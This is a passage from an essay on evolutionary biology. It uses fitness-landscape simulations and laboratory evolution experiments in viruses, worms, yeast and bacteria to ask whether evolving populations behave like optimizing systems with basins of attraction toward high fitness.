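Papkou and colleagues also simulated a million populations that started from random variants and moved one mutation at a time, with probabilities from Kimura's formula. Of these "adaptive walks", 76.5% ended on a high peak, taking 5.6 steps on average. In a more realistic simulation, where several variants could compete in the same population, 73.1% of populations reached a high peak within 100,000 generations.

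### A robust fitness target and a weak genotype target

In the network, 47.5% of the variants had uphill paths to all 74 high peaks. To see which peaks populations would reach, Papkou and colleagues picked 1,000 starting variants at random and ran 1,000 walks from each. Walks from a single start ended on a median of 31 different high peaks. On average, 36% of the walks from a given start ended on the high peak they reached most often.

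Most populations reached one of the 74 high peaks, which make up about one in 1,800 of the variants in the network. High fitness is therefore a robust target in this system. A particular genotype is a weak target, because we usually can't predict which sequence a population will end up with, even if we know exactly where it started.

The final sequence is partly constrained, though, because all 74 high peaks have either aspartic acid or glutamic acid as the second of the three amino acids. These are the two amino acids whose DNA codes begin with GA, so every high peak has G and A as its fourth and fifth letters, and the peaks differ only in the other seven. If the target is GA in those two positions, more than three-quarters of the walks reached it, although only one in 16 possible sequences has GA there. The original gene does too, so in ordinary *E. coli* selection only has to keep those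 two letters.

The failures were also concentrated among certain starting variants. For 21% of the 1,000 variants, all 1,000 walks failed to reach a high peak. If this sample is typical, walks from the remaining variants must have succeeded about 97% of the time to give the overall rate of 76.5%. For the target "any high peak", the landscape therefore seems to have a basin much like Flint's, from which populations nearly always reach the target, and a smaller region from which they hardly ever do.

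The size of this basin depends on which starting states we count. About 87% of the variants in the network have an enzyme that doesn't work, and wild bacteria would rarely start from one of these because they need the enzyme to grow. The 69% and 76.5% therefore mostly measure recovery from severe damage.

The landscape also covers only a small segment of one gene, and the evolution on it was simulated. The fitness measurements could not reliably detect differences below 5%, and about 11% of neighbouring variants differ by less than that. When Papkou and colleagues treated such variants as equally fit, the walks became longer but the high peaks remained accessible.

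A more serious limit is that all the measurements come from one environment. Quanta Magazine's *Evolving Bacteria Can Evade Barriers to ‘Peak’ Fitness* points out that a different antibiotic dose or a higher temperature would produce a different landscape. Papkou and colleagues give the example of a chemically modified trimethoprim. Two of the amino acid changes found among the high peaks also protect against the modified drug, but a third does not. Populations that are about equally fit today could therefore respond differently to the same rule perturbation because they reached different peaks.

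### What random landscapes lead us to expect

Papkou and colleagues concluded that existing theory could not explain why a landscape with so many peaks was so easy to climb. They thought *folA* had about as many peaks as a completely random landscape. Krug and Oros made a similar comparison by dividing the 18,019 functional variants by 28, which gives about 644 peaks for a random landscape, not many more than the 514 found in *folA*.

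Li and Zhang (2025), in *On the Probability of Reaching High Peaks in Fitness Landscapes*, showed that this kind of calculation is wrong. A functional variant is fitter than all its nonfunctional neighbours, so only its functional neighbours can prevent it from being a peak. Based on the number of links in the network, it has about 18 of these on average, not the 27 that the calculation assumes. When Li and Zhang shuffled the fitness values among the functional variants, they got 1,487 peaks on average. The real landscape has about a third as many, so it is far from random.

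Li and Zhang then compared the *folA* landscape with the Rough Mount Fuji model, in which fitness falls steadily with distance from a best sequence, but each genotype also gets a random bonus or penalty. In model landscapes with about the same size and share of peaks as *folA*, walks generally reached high peaks even more often than they did on *folA*. We should therefore expect high peaks to be easy to reach in a moderately rugged landscape with an overall slope. Li and Zhang attribute the initial surprise to nobody having worked out what to expect.

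Large basins are even less surprising. Srivastava and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Oros and Krug that the average peak's basin contains about 52.8% of all genotypes on completely random landscapes with long sequences and four letters at each position. But in Li and Zhang's simulations, only about a quarter of walks on random landscapes reached the highest 14% of peaks. A basin that covers half the landscape is therefore weak evidence that populations will reach the peak.

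The NK model covers the range between smooth and random landscapes. Fitness in the model is the sum of contributions from N positions, and each contribution depends on the letter at that position and the letters at K others. The landscape has one peak when K is 0 and is completely random when K is N − 1. In Li and Zhang's nine-letter version, the share of walks that reached the top 14% of peaks fell from 100% to 24.8% as K rose from 0 to 8.

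In longer sequences, however, a smoother landscape can make the best genotype harder to reach. Krug and Oros explain why with a version of the model in which positions interact only within separate groups. Suppose a sequence has 20 positions, arranged in ten pairs, with two possible letters at each position. Each pair then has four possible combinations, and each combination makes a random contribution to fitness. This landscape has about 18 peaks on average, compared with about 50,000 if each sequence's fitness were completely random.

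Suppose a population starts with the wrong letter at every position. To reach the best genotype, it needs an uphill path within every pair. A pair has no such path if its starting combination is the second best of the four, because both single mutations then lower fitness. That happens a third of the time, so the chance that all ten pairs have a path is (2/3)¹⁰, or about 1.7%. With 100 positions, the chance is less than two in a billion. On a long random landscape it is about 12%, even though that landscape has far more peaks.

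The population in this example almost never reaches the best genotype, but it always ends up with well above average fitness. At any peak, each pair's combination must beat the two that are one mutation away, so it is either the best or the second best of the four. If the contributions are random numbers between 0 and 1, the best averages 0.8 and the second best 0.6, compared with 0.5 for a combination picked at random.

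Krug and Oros also describe models of antibiotic resistance whose fitness landscapes are both very rugged and easy to climb. In these models, mutations that increase resistance slow growth when there is no drug. A population that has only some of a peak's mutations, or all of them plus extra ones, can reach that peak by gaining the missing mutations or losing the extra ones in any order. Papkou and colleagues found that their *folA* data did not show the trade-off one such model requires, so that model does not explain their results.

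### Other genes and binding sites

To see whether *folA* is typical, Li and Zhang simulated walks on six measured landscapes and counted how many reached the highest 14% of peaks. The share ranged from 32.4%, for a fluorescent protein from a sea anemone, to 96.9%. Higher peaks had larger basins in all six landscapes. This relationship was strongest in the fluorescent protein, with a correlation of 0.97, but most walks there still missed the highest peaks, so the relationship doesn't guarantee that most populations will reach a high peak.

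For *folA*, Li and Zhang used the full landscape, including the nonfunctional variants that Papkou and colleagues had removed. It has 4,055 peaks, and 69.1% of walks reached the top 14% of them. The original figure was 76.5%, but for a much stricter target. The top 14% here is 567 peaks, and only about 110 peaks in the landscape are fitter than the gene *E. coli* already has, so most of the peaks counted as high are less fit than that gene. Many of the additional peaks may also be measurement error, since differences between variants with a broken enzyme are hard to distinguish from noise.

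*The adaptive landscapes of three global Escherichia coli transcriptional regulators* (Westmann, Goldbach and Wagner, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against easy access. A regulator is a protein that attaches to a short stretch of DNA, its binding site, and turns a nearby gene up or down. For each of three regulators, the researchers varied eight letters of the binding site and measured how strongly the regulator controlled a gene with each of more than 30,000 versions of the site. Each landscape had over 2,000 peaks, nearly as many as, or slightly more than, when they shuffled the measurements at random.

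A peak counted as high if it gave stronger control than a natural binding site known to work well. When stronger control was assumed to mean higher fitness, only 10% to 15% of walks reached a high peak. This was almost three times the rate on the shuffled landscapes, so the real landscapes guide populations toward high peaks to some extent. In simulated populations of 100, where drift can carry a population off a low peak, the share rose to between 18% and 21%.

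Basin size can be misleading in these landscapes, because a peak with a large basin may attract few walks. The average high peak had uphill paths from 27% to 33% of the variants, depending on the regulator. Yet in one landscape, all 61 high peaks together attracted only 10% of the walks. The experiment produced no reliable data for between a third and half of the possible binding sites, so some apparent peaks may have an unmeasured fitter neighbour. For another regulator, *The highly rugged yet navigable regulatory landscape of the bacterial transcription factor TetR* reports that the basins of high peaks range from a single variant to 52.5% of all variants.

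A population may be unable to reach a particular genotype by a direct route even where it can easily reach high fitness. Krug and Oros mention 15 mutations that separate the spike protein of the original COVID-19 virus from that of the Omicron variant. The mutations could have arisen in about 1.3 trillion orders, but in none of them does the protein bind more tightly to human cells at every step. Li and Zhang's simulated walks on a landscape of the same mutations reached high peaks relatively often. The virus acquired all 15 mutations, so it must have taken a less direct route, or selection must have favoured something besides tight binding.

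In a small landscape, a single genotype can be a good target. Schulz, Tan and colleagues, in *Epistatic hotspots organize antibody fitness landscape and boost evolvability* (2025), measured the stability of all 1,024 combinations of ten mutations in an antibody. One mutation changed the effects of nearly all the others. It made the landscape more rugged, but it also redirected the uphill paths so that the most stable antibody was easier to reach. Most simulated populations that began with the unmutated antibody could reach the most stable one.

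It is unclear whether this would hold if more positions could vary. Baheti, Raj and Saini (2025), in *Variations and predictability of epistasis on an intragenic fitness landscape*, reanalysed the *folA* data and found that the best peak became less accessible as they included more positions. Editors at *eLife* judged the paper's claims inadequately supported, partly because the analysis did not account for measurement noise. But the result fits a pattern that Srivastava and colleagues report for Rough Mount Fuji landscapes. Allowing more letters at each position added uphill paths to the best peak but added even more to other peaks, so the share leading to the best peak fell.

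Srivastava and colleagues propose measuring landscapes by where populations actually end up. Their "navigational ruggedness" is

*R = 1 − Σ (probability of ending on a peak) × (fitness of that peak ÷ fitness of the best peak),*

where the sum is over all peaks. If 60% of populations end on the best peak and 40% on a peak half as fit, R is 1 − (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.2. If every population reaches the best peak, R is 0. This suits a fitness target better than basin size does, because it counts how often populations arrive and how good the result is. It says nothing about a genotype target, since two equally fit peaks count the same.

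### Peaks that take too long to reach

A population can also fail to reach a peak because the climb takes too long, even if there is only one peak and every step is uphill. Suppose there are three possible mutations, A, B and C, with the following fitnesses (in arbitrary units).

| Mutations present | Fitness |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| A | 1 |
| B | 1 |
| C | 3 |
| A and C | 4 |
| B and C | 4 |
| A, B and C | 5 |
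| A and B | 6 |

The only peak is "A and B", which is two uphill steps from the start. But a population that always takes the most beneficial mutation reaches it in four steps, by acquiring C, then A and B in either order, and then losing C.

With more positions, these detours can multiply. As Srivastava and colleagues explain, Artem Kaznatcheev showed in 2019 that on some landscapes with a single peak, the number of steps in such a climb grows faster than any fixed power of the number of positions. On one of these landscapes, with only 120 positions, the climb would take more than 400 million billion steps, compared with at most 120 if every mutation always had the same effect. If the population acquired a new mutation every second, the climb would take longer than the time since the Big Bang.

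This matters if the definition of optimization includes a time limit. Without one, the basin of the peak in Kaznatcheev's landscape is the whole landscape. If the population has to reach the peak within a time T, the basin contains only the states from which the climb is short enough. For any realistic T, it excludes some states from which every remaining step is uphill. A population in one of those states moves up Altair's ordering with every mutation, but it isn't an optimizing system in Flint's sense for the target "at the peak by time T". It may still be one for a target such as "fitness above a stated level", if the climb passes that level early on.

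Srivastava and colleagues caution that their models greatly simplify evolution, and that nobody knows whether such landscapes are common in nature or exist there at all. The *folA* landscape shows no sign of the problem. The shortest uphill path from a variant to a high peak averaged 6.65 mutations, compared with 6.06 if every direct route were open. But this landscape covers only nine DNA letters, and a whole gene could have much longer detours.

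Even on *folA*, the time limit makes a large difference. In the more realistic simulation, populations that reached a high peak took a median of 4,870 generations. If we stopped the test then, only about 37% of all populations would have reached one, roughly half the share that did within 100,000 generations.

Populations can also spend a long time among equally fit genotypes. Srivastava and colleagues describe simulations with biomorphs, branching figures that a computer draws from a list of numbers that act as genes. On average, 32% of the walks were still going after a million steps, because they were wandering among genotypes that produced equally fit figures. Li and Zhang suggest that in real genomes, which have far more positions, finding a fitter genotype among many equally fit ones may be a bigger problem than crossing valleys. Whether a population in that situation belongs to the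 basin depends on how long we are prepared to wait, since it isn't stuck on a low peak.

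## Laboratory populations pushed away from high fitness

The populations in the previous section were simulated, but biologists can also push living populations away from high fitness, as Flint imagines pushing the ball in the valley. They then let the populations evolve in a constant environment and see whether they return to high fitness. Biologists can lower fitness by breeding each generation from one or a few individuals, so that drift lets harmful mutations accumulate, or by deleting genes.

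A population that has lost fitness to a harmful mutation can regain it through reversion, in which a new mutation undoes the harmful one, or through compensatory evolution, in which mutations elsewhere in the genome make up for the harm. Only reversion restores the old genotype, so a population that recovers by compensation has returned to a fitness target but not to a genotype target.

### Viruses that start above and below a plateau

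Phi-6 is a virus that infects bacteria. *Experimental Evolution Studies in Φ6 Cystovirus* (Singhal, Balitactac et al., 2024) describes an experiment that Christina Burch and Lin Chao began in 1999 with a phi-6 clone from a line that had been accumulating harmful mutations. They let populations evolve from this clone, starting each round of growth with between 10 and 10,000 viruses, depending on the population. The larger populations gained fitness quickly, through mutations with large benefits. The smaller ones gained fitness in small steps, because mutations with large benefits are rare and a small population seldom contains one.

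Starting some populations above a supposed resting point and others below it is a better test for an attractor than starting them all below, since populations that climb from a low start might go on climbing forever. Silander, Tenaillon and Chao (2007), in *Understanding the Evolutionary Fate of Finite Populations*, did this with another bacterial virus, φX174. They used one ancestor with high fitness and made two with lower fitness by repeatedly picking viruses that grew poorly. They then let populations evolve for 90 rounds, or about 450 generations, while a chemical raised the mutation rate.

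When only three or ten viruses founded each round, all six populations that started with high fitness declined in fitness. Of the four that started lower, one gained fitness, two hardly changed and one fell slightly, so the two groups converged. When 30 or 100 viruses founded each round, five of six populations ended up fitter than the high-fitness ancestor. Silander and colleagues then kept three copies of the fittest of these at a population size of 250 for another 275 generations, and none changed significantly.

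Only one population rose in fitness, so there is little evidence that populations starting below their plateau climb to it. But the pattern matches the theory of drift, which predicts that each population size has its own fitness plateau and that smaller populations have lower ones. The populations converged only in fitness, since the viruses sequenced, one from each population, shared no more mutations than chance would produce.

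Silander and colleagues also found a likely reason why the small populations stopped declining. They compared the fitness of parents and offspring in three populations with high fitness and three with low fitness. Their best estimate was that none of the new mutations were beneficial in the fit populations, compared with 16% in the unfit ones, although the difference was statistically clear in only two of the three unfit populations. The average size of a mutation's effect hardly differed. As fitness falls, more mutations are beneficial, until their gains balance the losses from harmful ones. Muller's ratchet leads to extinction only if beneficial mutations remain too rare to stop it. *Rates of fitness decline and rebound suggest pervasive epistasis* supports this explanation. In its joint analysis of a damage experiment and a recovery experiment, the speed of both decline and recovery depended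 strongly on a line's initial fitness.

However, populations of the same virus do not always approach the same fitness plateau. In 2000, Burch and Chao let phi-6 populations evolve from two clones that shared an ancestor. Wells reports in *Can't get there from here* that populations from the two clones repeatedly approached different maximum fitnesses, and one population ended up less fit on average than the clone it started from. Wells suggests that this clone was already on a local peak. The target of the highest fitness phi-6 can reach therefore has a smaller basin of attraction than the target of reaching any plateau.

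### Worms with many harmful mutations

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* can fertilize itself, so a researcher can found each generation of a line with a single worm. Estes and Lynch (2003), in *Rapid fitness recovery in mutationally degraded lines of Caenorhabditis elegans*, took lines that had accumulated mutations this way and let them grow into large populations in which worms had to compete. Mean fitness recovered completely in fewer than 80 generations, although some lines recovered only partly.

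A follow-up study, *Selective sweeps and parallel mutation in the adaptive recovery from deleterious mutation* (2010), examined how one such line recovered. The line had been bred from a single worm in each of 323 generations and had lost nearly half its fitness. The researchers founded five populations from it and kept each at more than 1,000 worms. After 60 generations, all five were about as fit as the line's original ancestors.

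The researchers found 68 single-letter mutations from the period of damage, and all 68 were still present in each of the three recovered populations they sequenced. These populations had also acquired 28 new mutations between them. A neutral mutation would take about 4,000 generations to become fixed by drift in a population this size, so selection must have fixed the new ones, either because they raised fitness or because they were on the same DNA as one that did. The survey covered only about 80% of the genome and missed some kinds of mutation, but the populations almost certainly regained fitness without returning to their old genotype.

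Reversion is more common in some organisms. The same study cites experiments in which about 30% of the beneficial mutations in recovering φX174 were reversions, compared with about 5% in *Salmonella* bacteria recovering from the side effects of antibiotic resistance. A harmful change to one letter usually has only one exact reversal, but mutations at many other sites may compensate for it. The virus has fewer such sites because its genome is only about 5,300 letters long.

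More severe damage led to much less complete recovery. Farslow, Lipinski and colleagues (2015), in *Rapid Increase in frequency of gene copy-number variants during experimental evolution*, used a strain of *C. elegans* that can't fertilize itself. For 50 generations, they bred each line from one female and two males while suppressing a gene that repairs DNA. They then chose the five surviving lines whose fitness had fallen most. Females in these lines had 0.4% to 13% as many young as their ancestors.

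Farslow and colleagues divided each line into five large populations. After about 150 generations, the populations from one line had as many young as the original worms, those from another averaged 73% as many, and those from the other three averaged only 25% to 33%. Every line had improved, but four of the five had not reached the target of being as fertile as the original worms. Those four may have been stuck on low peaks or still climbing, and one measurement isn't enough to tell which.

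Some of the improvement in such experiments is unrelated to the damage. Farslow and colleagues found that undamaged control populations acquired some of the same gene duplications and deletions as the damaged ones, probably because these changes help worms live in a laboratory. Christy, Wernick and colleagues (2017), in *Adaptive evolution under extreme genetic drift in oxidatively stressed Caenorhabditis elegans*, tested a set of four mutations from a line of worms with a defective gene. The set helped both worms with the defect and healthy worms.

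The way a species reproduces may also affect how quickly it recovers. In *Slow Recovery from Inbreeding Depression Generated by the Complex Genetic Architecture*, Adams, Crist and colleagues (2021) mated brothers with sisters in a related worm that always needs two parents. The inbred worms recovered slowly, unlike self-fertilizing worms, which recover rapidly. Species that need two parents carry many harmful variants that have little effect until an animal inherits two copies. Inbreeding can make this happen for many variants at once, so it can do a lot of damage.

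### Cells with missing genes

Deleting a gene gives the experimenter much more control over the damage. It also rules out reversion, because no small mutation can restore a whole missing gene. In *The Genomic Landscape of Compensatory Evolution*, Szamecz, Boross and colleagues (2014) began with 187 yeast strains that each lacked one gene and grew at least 10% more slowly than normal. They let four populations of each strain evolve for 104 days, or about 400 generations, alongside 22 populations of undamaged yeast.

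The growth rate of the damaged populations rose by 23% on average, compared with 5% for the undamaged ones. A gain of 23% would take a strain from 80% of normal growth to about 98%. Szamecz and colleagues counted a population as compensated if it gained disproportionately more than the undamaged yeast did. In 68% of the strains, at least one of the four populations met this criterion.

That way of counting is generous, because if every population had a one in four chance of compensating, independently of the others, 68% of strains would have at least one success. The true share of successful populations is probably higher than one in four, because strains differed in how readily they recovered. However, strains with the mildest defects were the least likely to meet the criterion. They had little fitness to regain, so failing to meet it doesn't show that they were outside the basin.

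The yeast regained growth, but typically without reversing most of the changes in gene activity that the deletion had caused. When Szamecz and colleagues measured gene activity across the genome in eight strains, typically only 10% to 30% of the altered genes had moved back toward normal. Two populations that lacked the same gene shared on average only 5.3% of their mutated genes, though this was far more than the 0.1% shared by populations that lacked different genes.

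In one case, the researchers put the missing gene back into four evolved populations. Three of them then grew less well than yeast that had never lost the gene, so their new mutations had repaired a specific defect and were harmful without it. *Genetic interaction network has a very limited impact on the evolutionary trajectories* questions how general this is. That study followed two deletions in more detail, in yeast that grew continuously, and concluded that the missing gene's network of interactions had little influence on how the yeast evolved. It also mentions a study of 37 other deletions whose results agreed with those of Szamecz and colleagues. This dispute over how populations recover matters for a fitness target only if general adaptation improves undamaged yeast just as much, so that the gap between damaged and undamaged yeast remains.

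The same question arises in the most drastic of these experiments, reported in *Evolution of a minimal cell* (Moger-Reischer, Glass and colleagues, 2023). Earlier researchers had removed nearly every gene that the bacterium *Mycoplasma mycoides* could live without, which cut its genome from 901 genes to 493 and its fitness by 53%. Moger-Reischer's team let four populations of this minimal cell evolve for 300 days, or about 2,000 generations. Their average fitness in competition with the original 901-gene cell was then 0.998, where the original's fitness is 1.

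By that standard the recovery was complete. But Moger-Reischer and colleagues also let four populations of the original cell evolve, and these improved too. The researchers report that the minimal cell adapted 39% faster than the original. The minimal cell gained about 0.53 on their fitness scale, so if the 39% compares total gains, the original gained about 0.38 and ended near 1.38. The minimal cell had reached the original's starting fitness, but not the fitness the original would have reached by evolving without the damage.

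The result also depends on the measure of fitness. Removing the genes cut the cell's maximum growth rate by 57%, and evolution then raised the reduced rate by at most 68%, which would bring it to about 72% of the original. The day-long competitions also reflected other things that affect success, such as how soon cells start growing in fresh food. They are the better measure of reproductive success in that experiment, because the researchers moved 1% of each culture to fresh food every day. It is less clear that they would be better elsewhere.

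### Whether traits come back as well

The minimal cells were also 31% narrower than the originals, and after 2,000 generations they had not grown noticeably larger, while the original cells had nearly doubled in diameter. One cause was a mutation in a cell-division gene. Selection favoured it in both kinds of cell because it increased fitness, but it made the original cells wider and the minimal cells narrower because its effect on size depended on which other genes were present.

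Yulo, Desprat and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary rescue of spherical mreB deletion mutants of the rod-shape bacterium*, found an even clearer separation between fitness and form. *Pseudomonas fluorescens* is normally rod-shaped. Without the gene *mreB*, it becomes a sphere with about six times the normal volume on average, and its fitness falls to 0.77. The spherical cells vary greatly in size, and the largest and smallest often fail to produce living offspring.

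All ten populations without the gene returned to about their original fitness within 1,000 generations but remained spherical. Seven had mutations in the same gene involved in building the cell wall. When the researchers inserted one of these mutations into the unevolved spheres, the average cell volume fell to 3.9 cubic micrometres, close to the original 3.3. The populations therefore reached a target such as "cells of a consistent size" without ever becoming "rod-shaped". Yulo and colleagues had traced the loss of fitness to uneven cell size, so we would expect selection to restore consistent size.

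If survival depends on the lost trait itself, evolution can restore it very quickly. *Evolutionary rewiring of bacterial regulatory networks* (Taylor, Mulley and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment with the same species, which swims with whip-like flagella. The team deleted *fleQ*, the gene that switches on the genes for flagella, and a gene the bacteria need for sliding. They then put the bacteria on soft agar, where cells that couldn't move would use up the food around them and starve.

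The bacteria regained flagella within four days, in two steps. First, a mutation in one of three genes that control the use of nitrogen probably made a regulator called NtrC overactive, so that it began to switch on the flagellum genes as well as its usual ones. These bacteria spread slowly. Then a mutation in the gene for NtrC shifted the regulator's activity toward the flagellum genes, and the bacteria spread faster. The team saw the same two steps in two strains. Regaining flagella this way disrupted the bacteria's control of nitrogen.

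The basin for swimming includes more than this one route. In *Evolutionary innovation through transcription factor rewiring in microbes*, researchers deleted the gene for NtrC as well, and some bacteria still regained flagella by recruiting a different regulator. But *fleQ* and *ntrC* belong to a family of 22 related regulators, and *Transcription Factor Promiscuity Drives Regulatory Rewiring and Evolvability in Gene Networks* stresses that some are much easier to recruit than others. In all these experiments, the genes for the flagellum were intact. The bacteria had to evolve a new way to turn those genes on, which is much easier than evolving the flagellum again.

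### Reversing the direction of selection

The damage in these experiments is a state perturbation, because the environment stays the same. In reverse evolution, biologists let a population or a molecule adapt to new conditions and then restore the old ones. Changing the conditions is a rule perturbation, and undoing it tests whether the system returns by the same path.

In *Reverse evolution leads to genotypic incompatibility despite functional and active site convergence*, researchers selected an enzyme for a new chemical activity until it had accumulated 26 changes among its 333 amino acids. When they then selected for its original activity, that activity returned, but only five of the 26 changes reversed, and the enzyme acquired nine new mutations. It ended up with 28 differences from the original enzyme, up from 26. Further rounds of selection produced neither more reversals nor more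 activity.

Some of the changes that remained had never harmed the original activity, so selection did not remove them. Traits may persist in whole organisms for the same reason. *The Single-Stranded RNA Bacteriophage Qβ Adapts Rapidly to High Temperatures* reports on a virus that adapted to 45.3 degrees Celsius over about 1,260 generations. These populations kept their fitness at the higher temperature after researchers let them adapt to 37.2 degrees again. Heat tolerance apparently harmed the virus little in cooler conditions, so those conditions did not select against it.

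The *folA* landscape suggested that equally fit populations might respond differently to a new environment, and the evolved yeast populations did. Szamecz and colleagues measured the growth of 237 of their evolved yeast populations in 14 other environments. The evolved populations grew better than the unevolved strains in 52% of the combinations of population and environment, and worse in 8%. Populations lacking the same gene also differed more from one another in these environments than in the one where they had evolved.

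Kingma, Glazenburg and colleagues (2026), in *Global genetic rewiring during compensatory evolution in the yeast polarity network*, studied further genetic damage instead of new environments. Their yeast had a defect in the system that distinguishes one end of a cell from the other, and further gene deletions had partly repaired the defect. When they disrupted genes throughout the genome, the repaired yeast tolerated a different set of disruptions from normal yeast. Some of these differences were in processes with no clear connection to the original defect. So a population's recovery from one state perturbation can make it more vulnerable to some later ones and less vulnerable to others.

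### Where the basin ends

Most of these experiments started well inside the basin, because the populations had to survive the procedure. Szamecz and colleagues moved 0.5% of each yeast culture to fresh food every two days, so a population that multiplied less than 200-fold in that time would have shrunk with each transfer. They used only strains that could still grow, since a yeast cell missing an essential gene would have had no descendants to evolve. Moger-Reischer and colleagues likewise began with a cell that earlier researchers had designed to live.

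Lines can also die out before the test begins, which excludes them from the results. Farslow and colleagues, for example, could choose only from lines that had survived 50 generations of damage. In other cases there may be no lost fitness to recover. *Outcrossing Complicates Mutation Purging by Trapping Single Nucleotide Polymorphisms* reports that three strains of worms were back at their original fitness three generations after exposure to chemicals that cause mutations. But none of the strains had shown a clear loss of fitness, and one had briefly become fitter, so this is weak evidence of a wide basin.

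The worms in Farslow's experiment probably came closest to the point where a population can no longer replace itself. In the worst of the five lines, females had about two young on average. Every worm in this strain needs two parents, so a population shrinks if its females average fewer than two surviving young. Even the worst line improved once its populations were large, so the basin for the target "fitter than now" seems to extend almost to that limit. The basin for the target "as fit as the ancestor within 150 generations" excludes at least some states well inside that limit.

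The time limit matters more for animals that breed slowly. In *Sexual Selection Does Not Increase the Rate of Compensatory Adaptation*, fruit flies carried a mutation that gives males extra, misplaced sex combs, which are rows of bristles, called teeth, on the legs. After 24 generations, these combs had lost only about half a tooth on average. Yeast completes that many generations in about a week in Szamecz and colleagues' conditions.

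A shrinking population may adapt in time to avoid extinction, which biologists call evolutionary rescue. Taylor's bacteria are an example, since they would have starved if they hadn't regained the ability to swim. Rescue is more likely when more individuals live before the population would die out, because each is another chance for the right mutation.

Suppose a population shrinks by 10% per generation, and one individual in a million has a new mutation that would let its carriers increase by 5% per generation. Each new mutant's lineage has about a 10% chance of escaping early loss through drift. If the population starts with 10,000 members, about 100,000 individuals will live before it dies out, and the chance that such a mutation rescues it is about 1%. The chance is about 63% for a starting population of a million, and rescue is almost certain for ten million. If the population of a million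 instead shrinks by half each generation, only a fifth as many individuals live, and the chance falls to 18%.

The edge of the basin is therefore probabilistic, and its position depends on population size and the speed of decline as well as on genotype. This makes it risky to extend the laboratory results to large animals. Moger-Reischer and colleagues kept at least 20 million cells at every transfer, so each letter of the genome mutated more than 250 times during the experiment. A few thousand mice would have to rely mostly on variants they already carried. Gamblin, Marrec and Olazcuaga point out that a sharp fall in numbers also removes some of these variants, which may prevent the population from adapting to the next change even if its numbers have recovered.

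## Laboratory populations evolved repeatedly from the same and different starts

Biologists also evolve undamaged populations side by side to see whether evolution takes the same course twice. The paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould made this question famous in his 1989 book *Wonderful Life*. He imagined rewinding the "tape of life" and letting it run again, and expected any replay to follow "a pathway radically different from the road actually taken". Gould thought the experiment was impossible, but biologists have since done it on a small scale with populations in flasks.

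### Gould's argument in terms of basins

In *Replaying Life's Tape* (2006), the philosopher John Beatty found two claims in Gould's argument. The first, unpredictability, is that the same ancestor in the same environment can lead to different outcomes. The second, causal dependence, is that the outcome depends on which ancestor a lineage started from.

Beatty illustrates the view that Gould rejected with a marble at the bottom of a bowl. The marble could have rolled there from anywhere inside the lip, so you can't tell from its position where it started. Flint's ball in the valley illustrates the same idea. Gould was in effect denying that evolution is an optimizing system, at least for targets defined by the forms of organisms.

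Causal dependence means that the configuration space has several basins, so two lineages in the same environment can reach different end states if they start in different basins. Unpredictability means that some starting states don't belong to any one basin, because chance determines which end state the population reaches. Beatty attributes this chance to which mutations arise and in what order, not to genetic drift, so it would affect large populations too.

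Either claim can be true of a narrow target and false of a broad one. Gould argued for causal dependence on the grounds that a lineage's ancestry limits the variation available to selection. Beatty's example is that neither whales nor fish have legs, but whales still have rudimentary hip bones from their four-legged ancestors. Both kinds of ancestor were in the basin of the target "a swimming animal without legs", but whales have not reached the target "a swimming animal with no remnant of walking".

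Gould was inconsistent about where a replay should start. He wrote of running the tape "from an identical starting point", but also of altering an early event slightly. Beatty, in a 2017 post also called *Replaying Life's Tape*, argues that Gould meant identical starts, because in his main example Gould starts with all the animals of one Cambrian community and asks whether the same few would survive again. Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, think that several passages in Gould's book fit altered starts better.

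Under Flint's definition, a replay from an identical start tests robustness to internal noise, and one from an altered start tests robustness to a perturbation of the state. A chance difference early in a replay acts as an altered start for everything after it, so Blount and colleagues treat Gould's two claims as aspects of a single property, path dependence.

### Separating adaptation, chance and history

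In 1995, Michael Travisano and colleagues published an experiment, described by Blount and colleagues, that measured both effects at once. Twelve populations of *E. coli* had evolved from a single clone for 2,000 generations with glucose as their food. Travisano's team took one clone from each and founded three new populations from it, for a total of 36. These evolved for another 1,000 generations in the same medium, with the sugar maltose in place of glucose.

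The design separates three causes of change. The rise in average fitness across all 36 populations measures adaptation. Differences among the three populations from the same clone measure chance, because those populations also shared an environment. Any differences between the twelve groups beyond those due to chance measure history.

Suppose there are only two clones, with initial fitnesses of 0.6 and 1.0. The three populations from the less fit clone end at 1.15, 1.17 and 1.19, and the three from the fitter clone end at 1.21, 1.23 and 1.25. Average fitness has risen by 0.4, from 0.8 to 1.2. The gap between the groups has shrunk from 0.4 to 0.06, so most of the effect of history is gone. Chance accounts for differences of about 0.02 among populations from the same clone. In terms of basins, the two starts lead to nearly the same place, and the remaining differences indicate how narrow that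 place is.

In the real experiment, the clones differed greatly in initial fitness on maltose, and their descendants quickly converged. Travisano (1993) reports that after 1,000 generations, adaptation was almost five times as important to fitness as ancestry, and ancestry was three times as important as chance. This is good evidence that all twelve starts lie in a basin for high fitness on maltose. But the twelve clones shared an ancestor only 2,000 generations earlier, so these starts cover a tiny part of the configuration space.

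The same calculation works for any trait, such as cell size, but populations that converge in fitness may not converge in size. Selection affects size only to the extent that size affects growth, and several sizes may allow equally fast growth. Blount and colleagues surveyed 51 laboratory experiments on 17 species and found that replicate populations often respond alike to some degree. However, the populations differ more in the traits behind fitness than in fitness itself, and they differ most in their genes. *Genotypic but not phenotypic historical contingency revealed by viral experimental evolution* fits this pattern, since history affected the viruses' genes but not the traits measured.

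Blount and colleagues conclude that, overall, selection is less able to make populations converge the longer they have been apart and the more their past environments differed. They do mention a study of 230 yeast strains, bred from two very different parents, in which later adaptation erased most of the effect of earlier history. But *E. coli* strains from different host animals adapted to a glucose medium at different rates, and their initial fitness did not fully explain this.

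*Fitness of evolving bacterial populations is contingent on deep and shallow history* (2022) describes an experiment that varied both older and recent evolutionary history. The researchers took four natural strains of *E. coli* and made three more versions of each, each with a different beneficial mutation. They founded three populations from each of these 16 types in each of four environments, 192 in all, and let them evolve for 2,000 generations. Both the strain and the added mutation affected the outcome, but only the mutation's effect was predictable. So one can know that two starting points lie in different basins without being able to predict where either leads.

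### Twelve populations from one clone

The twelve populations that Travisano used belong to the long-term evolution experiment, which Richard Lenski began in 1988. Every day, researchers move 1% of each culture to fresh medium, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold in about 6.6 generations. Every 500 generations, the researchers freeze a sample that they can later revive. According to *Bacterial evolution during human infection*, the populations have passed 75,000 generations.

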